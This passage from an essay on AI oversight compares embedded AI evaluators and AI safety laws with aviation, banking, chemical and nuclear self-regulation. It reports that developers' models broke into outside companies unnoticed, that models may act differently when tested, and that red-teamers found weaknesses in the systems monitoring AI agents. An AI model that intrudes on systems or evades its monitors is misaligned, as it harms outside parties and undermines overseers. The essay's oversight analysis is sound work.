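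The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing first intended it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It would act only if the aircraft was pitched steeply and under strong acceleration, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now trigger it, and it could act repeatedly.

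That month Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had been expanded but that the officials who decided on pilot training didn't. The agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about problems. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In 2015 another representative asked in an email whether the failure of one sensor could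 set off MCAS, but the design went ahead with one sensor.

Boeing paid and promoted the employees who approved its work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

FAA managers also overruled their own engineers, who wanted better protection for the cables that control the MAX's rudder because fragments from a broken engine could cut them. The managers sided with Boeing, which argued that a redesign so late in the programme would be impractical. The decision is evidence of Boeing's influence at the FAA, but the cables played no part in either crash.

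On 5 October 2018 a new law gave manufacturers a larger role in certifying their own aircraft. On 29 October a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life without a fix. The agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

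The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, a stronger power than any AI evaluator has. It didn't, partly because it had too little information of its own. But the FAA was also delegating heavily between February 2009 and April 2018, when no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline flight. Delegation may work well for familiar designs but fail for a new function that only the manufacturer understands, and AI models are closer to the second case.

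### Reform, a missing door plug and the return of some powers

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf. The act also made it illegal to interfere with their work, required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Boeing still pays the people it chooses. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the act found that Boeing's changes had made retaliation against them harder but hadn't ruled it out, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

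By then the FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, but this didn't prevent the next failure. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 with 177 people on board, all of whom survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without four bolts, and that nobody had made the required record of the plug's removal. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that the FAA's audits had missed repeated problems with such records.

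The FAA signed each certificate independently, but its inspectors hadn't watched the work. The agency's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators that its approach had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX and sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories.

In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some of these certificates for the 737 MAX and 787, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely, which is a sensible reason given the door plug failure. But delegation also grew this way before the crashes, as an overstretched regulator handed routine work to a company that had recently done well. The alternating weeks at least let the FAA compare the problems its own staff find with the ones that Boeing reports.

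### What bank examiners show

Amodei compared embedded AI evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The evidence on those supervisors is mixed.

Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule, using the same rules and the same rating scale from 1 to 5. This allowed Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi to compare how two agencies judged the same bank about a year apart, without the bank choosing between them.

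"Inconsistent Regulators," a study of US bank supervision, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often when their turn came to examine the same banks. Banks in states with more lenient examiners later failed more often, which suggests that the leniency was a mistake.

The researchers looked for signs that state examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them and found none. The difference in leniency between agencies was related instead to how much weight each gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to its resources. A well-meaning AI evaluator could be lenient for similar reasons, for instance if its staff thought a harsh finding would help a less careful developer take the lead. Rules against taking a job at the company wouldn't prevent this kind of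 leniency.

David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, wrote the best-known account of capture at a bank regulator in a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The bank's president, William Dudley, had asked why its supervisors failed to anticipate the financial crisis. Beim and a colleague interviewed about two dozen people and found excessive deference to the banks and a fear of contradicting superiors. One interviewee said of examiners stationed inside a bank, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

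Beim's interviews took place after a disaster, when people were looking for an explanation, and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices. They also point to two separate problems, deference to bankers and fear of disagreeing with one's own managers. Moving examiners to a new bank every few years might reduce the deference but would do nothing about the fear.

Distance also seems to make supervision worse. In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings institutions in several southern US states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff quit. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that examinations became less frequent, and that the institutions took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. The harm came mainly from losing experienced people. AI oversight would face the same danger if strict rotation drove away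 the few who understand the models.

### The new evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work on these terms. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later.

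The table compares the terms. All four of OpenAI's assessors may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Arrangement | Scope | Veto over findings | Redaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | None | Set categories of sensitive information, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | METR published its first assessment a week after the work ended |
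| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models undermine human control | None, but OpenAI must confirm anything learned only from employees | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request one |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models train by earning rewards | None | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one |
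| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Complete for results on models used only inside OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI sees the report first and can request one |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | None | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one |

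None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a release or a training run. The companies chose all of the evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part.

METR has gone furthest inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information for that assessment, a broader right than the one EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes, which covers only set categories. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published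 a list of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Members of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR may well be right, but outsiders have to trust it, as they would a Gujarat auditor whose readings nobody could repeat.

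OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce will work with a handful of models and selected tests, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish a list of the requests and answers. That list could help outsiders see whether refusals are becoming more frequent, which is a common form of decline.

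Transluce can't stop a release itself, but its full findings will go directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop one if it is willing to act.

Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to talk to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. After October's dismissals at OpenAI, employees may hesitate to approach an assessor even when the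 rules allow it.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. An evaluator that a developer might buy has another reason to stay on good terms with that developer, though Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour.

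Even so, the terms are better than they were. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes parts of the company's earlier contracts, which required OpenAI's written approval before an outside tester could publish anything. Transluce now has editorial control, apart from the two restrictions in the table. But the earlier contracts treated results from unreleased models as confidential, and Transluce still can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

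### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outside testers used to work mostly on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, and those risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

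After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, without anyone noticing at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. An evaluator testing only the finished model would have had no reason to look for them, but one with access to the company's logs might have.

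Short visits have already produced useful findings. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR's *Updates* reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also found new weaknesses. Neither company's own staff had found these problems, so the visitors' skill mattered as well as their access.

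The door plug and the move from Little Rock both support keeping overseers close to the work. The FAA learned little from records because some jobs had never been recorded, and bank supervision suffered when experienced staff left. An AI evaluator would benefit from direct access, such as the right to pick training runs at random and read the original logs, and from staff who stay long enough to understand them.

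### How closeness could lead to capture

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules.

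METR is more financially independent. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive financially if a company stopped working with it. But if METR lost access to Anthropic, it would find the company's internal research much harder to study, and donations can't replace that access.

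So far METR hasn't behaved like a captured evaluator. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's first risk report and published both its original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall danger was low, so its criticism did the company little harm. A harder test would come if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release when Anthropic needed the revenue.

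The Boeing and banking cases suggest that watching individuals for bad motives wouldn't be enough. Boeing's representatives knew about problems but had no good way to raise them without risking their careers, and state bank examiners were lenient even though the researchers found no sign that they wanted jobs at the banks. The arrangements that helped in Gujarat and revealed the leniency in banking were built into the system. Auditors and clients couldn't choose each other, and a second person sometimes checked the same plant or bank.

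AI developers could adopt some of this without losing the benefits of working closely with evaluators. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce could take turns leading the assessment at each company in a preset order, with some staff staying on through each change to preserve knowledge. A second evaluator could reassess a random sample of the redacted evidence, which would let outsiders compare evaluators' judgements without revealing Anthropic's research methods to its rivals. There may currently be too few qualified evaluators to do this, and each new team would add to the risk of leaks.

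In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. This right protects readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a full one, but OpenAI could still leave Apollo out next time. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address staff moving between the two sides.

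Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. The proposal would protect evaluators most if someone other than the developer chose them and decided whether to renew their access.

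## Industry self-regulation and law as sources of correction

An AI developer that invites evaluators in can later stop inviting them. Its competitors could make that harder by agreeing on common rules and checking that everyone follows them, and a government could make it illegal. The American nuclear power and chemical industries both set up ways to police themselves, after disasters in 1979 and 1984 respectively. The nuclear industry's system had inspectors, insurers and a strong regulator behind it, while the chemical industry's relied mostly on companies' own reports.

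### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies.

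The codes prescribed practices but set no performance targets. They required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

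In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product. About 1,500 firms owned the plants. The 130 to 160 firms in the programme were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

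Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. After 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. Some of the analysis suggests that membership slowed companies' improvement, but that result is no longer statistically significant when each company is compared with its own earlier record, a method that depends on the few firms that joined or left. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so members could truthfully say they were polluting much less than before.

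One weakness in this comparison is that companies chose whether to join. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, so the researchers ran statistical checks for problems of this kind.

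The data covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did no better than equivalent plants at other companies, and in several versions of the analysis their air pollution was 7% to 9% higher. The average plant improved by 6% a year, so joining would have set it back by more than a year. The raw figures favoured members, whose air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for other companies.

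The programme seems to have done much better at preventing accidents. In a separate 2013 article, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut accidents at chemical plants by about two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas slightly higher emissions do neither. Voluntary codes may work well where companies already have strong reasons to be careful and need help doing so.

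From 2002 the association replaced the codes with a single management system and began requiring outside certification. An industry representative cited the new system and outside checks on security in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article about Lenox's research. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report said their research directly helped to improve the programme. The reform addressed the complaint that nobody checked members' compliance, but both pollution studies use data from before it took effect, so they can't show whether it worked. Members also hire their own certifiers, as Gujarat's polluting plants once hired their auditors.

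### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. About every two years, an INPO team spends several weeks at each plant watching people work. Many people on the team come from other utilities, which lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team measures the plant against standards that often go beyond the law, gives it a numerical grade, and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO later checks that the company has fixed the problems.

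INPO also shows the grades to all the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, as Joseph Rees described in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. An executive whose plant has done badly must sit among people who know it, and who could lose their own licences if an accident at that plant angered the public. The public never sees the reports, which makes it easier for staff to talk openly but means outsiders mostly have to trust INPO's account of itself.

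Bad grades also cost utilities money, because their shared insurer reads INPO's reports and the grades affect premiums, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to cooperate. It says it has never needed to, and that suspension would limit the company's ability to get insurance. Devanney, an engineer who prefers INPO to the government's regulator, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to help pay for a very costly accident at any other plant.

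INPO did not have this authority from the beginning. Some members challenged it during its first five years, the CSIS slides say, and senior executives responded by strengthening it. INPO could still be slow. In December 1984 it found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and called the problems longstanding, according to TMIA's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by a local campaign group. The plant kept running for more than two years, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered it to shut down. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter and the company's top two executives soon left, so peer pressure worked on them only after the regulator had acted.

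INPO reports that the typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum possible electricity in the early 1980s and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

These are large improvements, but nobody can say how much INPO contributed to them. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had. The NRC tightened its rules over the same years, and operators gained experience. A plant that rarely shuts down also earns more, so operators had a financial reason to do much of what INPO asked.

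### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, not designed for the purpose, was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

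The signs had been there for years. Engineers had seen deposits of acid on the lid and assumed they were harmless. Rust had clogged filters in the plant's air monitors so badly that staff were changing them every other day. INPO's inspectors had visited while the damage was growing and hadn't stopped it.

The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, failed too. In 2001 it wanted plants like Davis-Besse to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, and its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The owner asked to wait for the plant's next refuelling, and the two sides compromised on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision.

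INPO then sent a report to every American plant, and says all of them carried out its recommendations. In 2005 it added principles of safety culture to its inspection standards. In a 2004 report reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the NRC to deal more aggressively with the problems the case had exposed. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) found that the NRC's oversight had improved but still needed refinement. INPO and the NRC both corrected themselves, but only after a near-disaster they hadn't prevented.

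### Why nuclear self-regulation was stronger

King and Lenox thought the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had succeeded because someone could punish companies that cheated. INPO had twice shown its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry's association had no comparable means of punishment, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders", people with enough access to judge a company and enough independence to act on what they find.

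Competition may matter as much. In the 1980s most American utilities sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so a utility that closed a plant for repairs didn't lose customers to the utilities that had criticised it. Some competition has since arrived, and INPO has survived it. The two industries differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

The oil industry later had a chance to copy INPO. After the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster in 2010, a presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, considered a self-regulating body based on INPO to supplement federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The commission's final report, whose chapter on the industry is titled *Safety is not proprietary*, backed the idea. In 2011 the industry set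 up its new safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group, although the commission had warned against that. INPO, by contrast, refuses to lobby for nuclear power because it thinks this would damage its credibility.

### The White House accord on AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

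- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

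| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company | INPO staff and people from other utilities | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | The chief executive, fellow executives and the insurer | A committee of the company's own board |
| Cost of a bad result | None in practice | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possibly no insurance | None announced |
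| Regulator that can step in | Enforces pollution laws, not the codes | Can close the plant | None under the accord |

The accord asks for outside audits, which Responsible Care lacked for more than a decade. But the audit results go to the company's own directors, so a company that ignores a bad audit risks little unless someone leaks it. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Under the accord, a report on those warnings would have gone to a board committee, which might have helped if the committee had been willing to overrule management.

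Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay in July by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. An AI body with the same powers would resemble INPO, while one that only published test results would be closer to Responsible Care. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour unless, among other things, companies have to fix what the testers find.

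### Calls to slow down, and antitrust law

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture".

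Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law restricts such agreements because companies that jointly hold back a product can charge more for the old one. Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, but a lawyer would probably advise the companies to say less to each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

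A law avoids this problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't making an agreement with each other. It also removes each company's fear that it will wait while the others carry on. In a November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks again called this regulatory capture. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced in the same essay, partly met Sacks's earlier challenge.

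No American law binds Chinese developers. Amodei conceded in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since a longer delay would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. The same problem limits any agreement that covers only some competitors.

### Could insurance do for AI what it does for reactors?

AI companies could insure each other against catastrophes, as nuclear operators do. Suppose six developers agree to split the cost of any accident equally, and one causes $60 billion of damage. Each pays $10 billion, so every member has a strong reason to check beforehand how careful the others are. But the company at fault also pays only $10 billion of the damage it caused. Unless members are inspected and pay higher premiums after a bad inspection, a shared fund could make all of them less careful.

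Insurers also need to know roughly how likely an accident is. Nuclear insurers can estimate this from decades of operating records and a grade for every plant, but AI insurers have only a short history to work from. One flaw in a popular model could also lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims, because insurers were reluctant to provide enough cover.

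Inspections by competitors would be harder too. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, which was easy to promise when they hardly competed. Rubio-Licht reports that Musk proposed in September that the leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Testing a finished model reveals relatively little. An inspection like INPO's would show competitors how a company trains its models, which is what the company most wants to hide, so independent evaluators would probably have to do the inspecting.

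### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

American states and the European Union have begun to require the safety frameworks that companies used to write voluntarily.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | What the company still defines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Its danger thresholds, tests and safeguards |
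| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Much of the standard that auditors will apply |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; signatories of the code send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office | Its risk levels and what it considers acceptable, which the AI Office can question |

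The state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decisions. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

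SB 53 matters more for the information it brings out than for its fines. A large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes materially false statements about following it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. In terms of the earlier condition for keeping a rule, these provisions raise the chance that someone discovers a violation, and they may increase the harm to a company's reputation by far more than the fine.

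The EU's code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Illinois goes furthest in checking developers. Its law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a company could still pass an audit if its framework sets its thresholds too high.

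### Does enforcing promises make companies promise less?

A company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose it is 90% sure it can keep a particular promise. In California, the 10% chance of breaking it means an expected fine of at most $100,000, which is trivial. In the EU, a company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined €1.2 billion, so the expected fine for the same promise could reach €120 million. If enforcement discourages ambitious promises, the effect should be stronger in the EU.

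The timing of companies' retreats mostly suggests causes other than California's SB 53. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each narrowed a safeguard or made it conditional by May 2025, before the governor signed the law in September. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, but the reasons it published concerned competitors, politics and the difficulty of the safeguards. Legal advice might also have influenced the decision without appearing in the explanation.

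Anthropic and OpenAI have also found a way to limit their legal exposure, by each writing a legal compliance framework separate from their main safety policy. This may encourage them to keep ambitious goals in the voluntary document, where failure is less likely to break the law. It could also leave regulators enforcing the less demanding document.

Vague wording has the same effect. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's defence is that its framework was ambiguous. If that defence works, companies' lawyers have good reason to prefer ambiguous wording.

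So far there is better evidence that companies protect themselves with separate documents and loose wording than that the law has made them abandon safeguards. Either way, legislators could reduce the problem by writing some minimum requirements into the law itself, so that a company would gain nothing by promising less.

### Laws can weaken too

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The requirement ended without any AI company having to break a rule or change its own policy. Because a president can revoke an executive order alone, it is easier to undo than a company charter that needs a supermajority to change.

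Statutes are harder to repeal, but they can be weakened before they take effect. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The version that will take effect omits the ban and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

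Federal politicians have also tried to override the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding, though a president can't repeal a state's law. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) cites the order and describes the country as further from governing AI than it was a few years ago.

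Duball reports that in late September 2026 Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation and had neither overridden nor replaced the state laws. In November New York began registering the developers its act will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state laws have survived, but a company deciding how much to spend on compliance in 2028 can't be sure they will still exist.

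A law can also weaken without anyone changing it. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so enforcement depends on whether that office has the staff, technical knowledge and will to sue some of the state's richest companies. In 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the legal power to close the Davis-Besse nuclear plant but did not use it.

### The case against early rules

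Opponents of early regulation argue that lawmakers will make today's mistakes permanent. If a state had copied Anthropic's first scaling policy into law in 2023, developers might still have to put strict safeguards on any model that could copy itself, a requirement that Anthropic dropped a year later. Detailed rules can also distract people from danger. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the nuclear industry had come to equate safety with complying with regulations.

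Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture is that rules may favor large developers over newcomers, because large developers can afford compliance departments and may help write the rules. The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws largely answers this complaint by exempting small companies. A threshold is a weaker answer for Amodei's proposals, because a government that can block training runs can also use that power against companies it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes such misuse easy to imagine.

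Voluntary agreements are easier to change than laws, which is part of their appeal to people who distrust regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" but says that other questions remain unanswered. But the same flexibility makes voluntary standards easy to abandon, and in Responsible Care it produced no measurable reduction in pollution for more than a decade.

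The risk of locking in a bad rule is greatest when a law specifies technical details. The current state laws mostly avoid this by letting companies define their own thresholds. The main number they fix is the amount of computing that makes a model a "frontier" model, and that threshold could miss a dangerous model that a company trained more efficiently. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to such definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

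## What institutional history can tell us about whether an arrangement will last

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the oldest frontier safety framework is just over three years old. Anyone asking whether these arrangements will last has to reason from older institutions, and the answer depends heavily on which ones they pick.

### Disasters, survivors and a fair comparison

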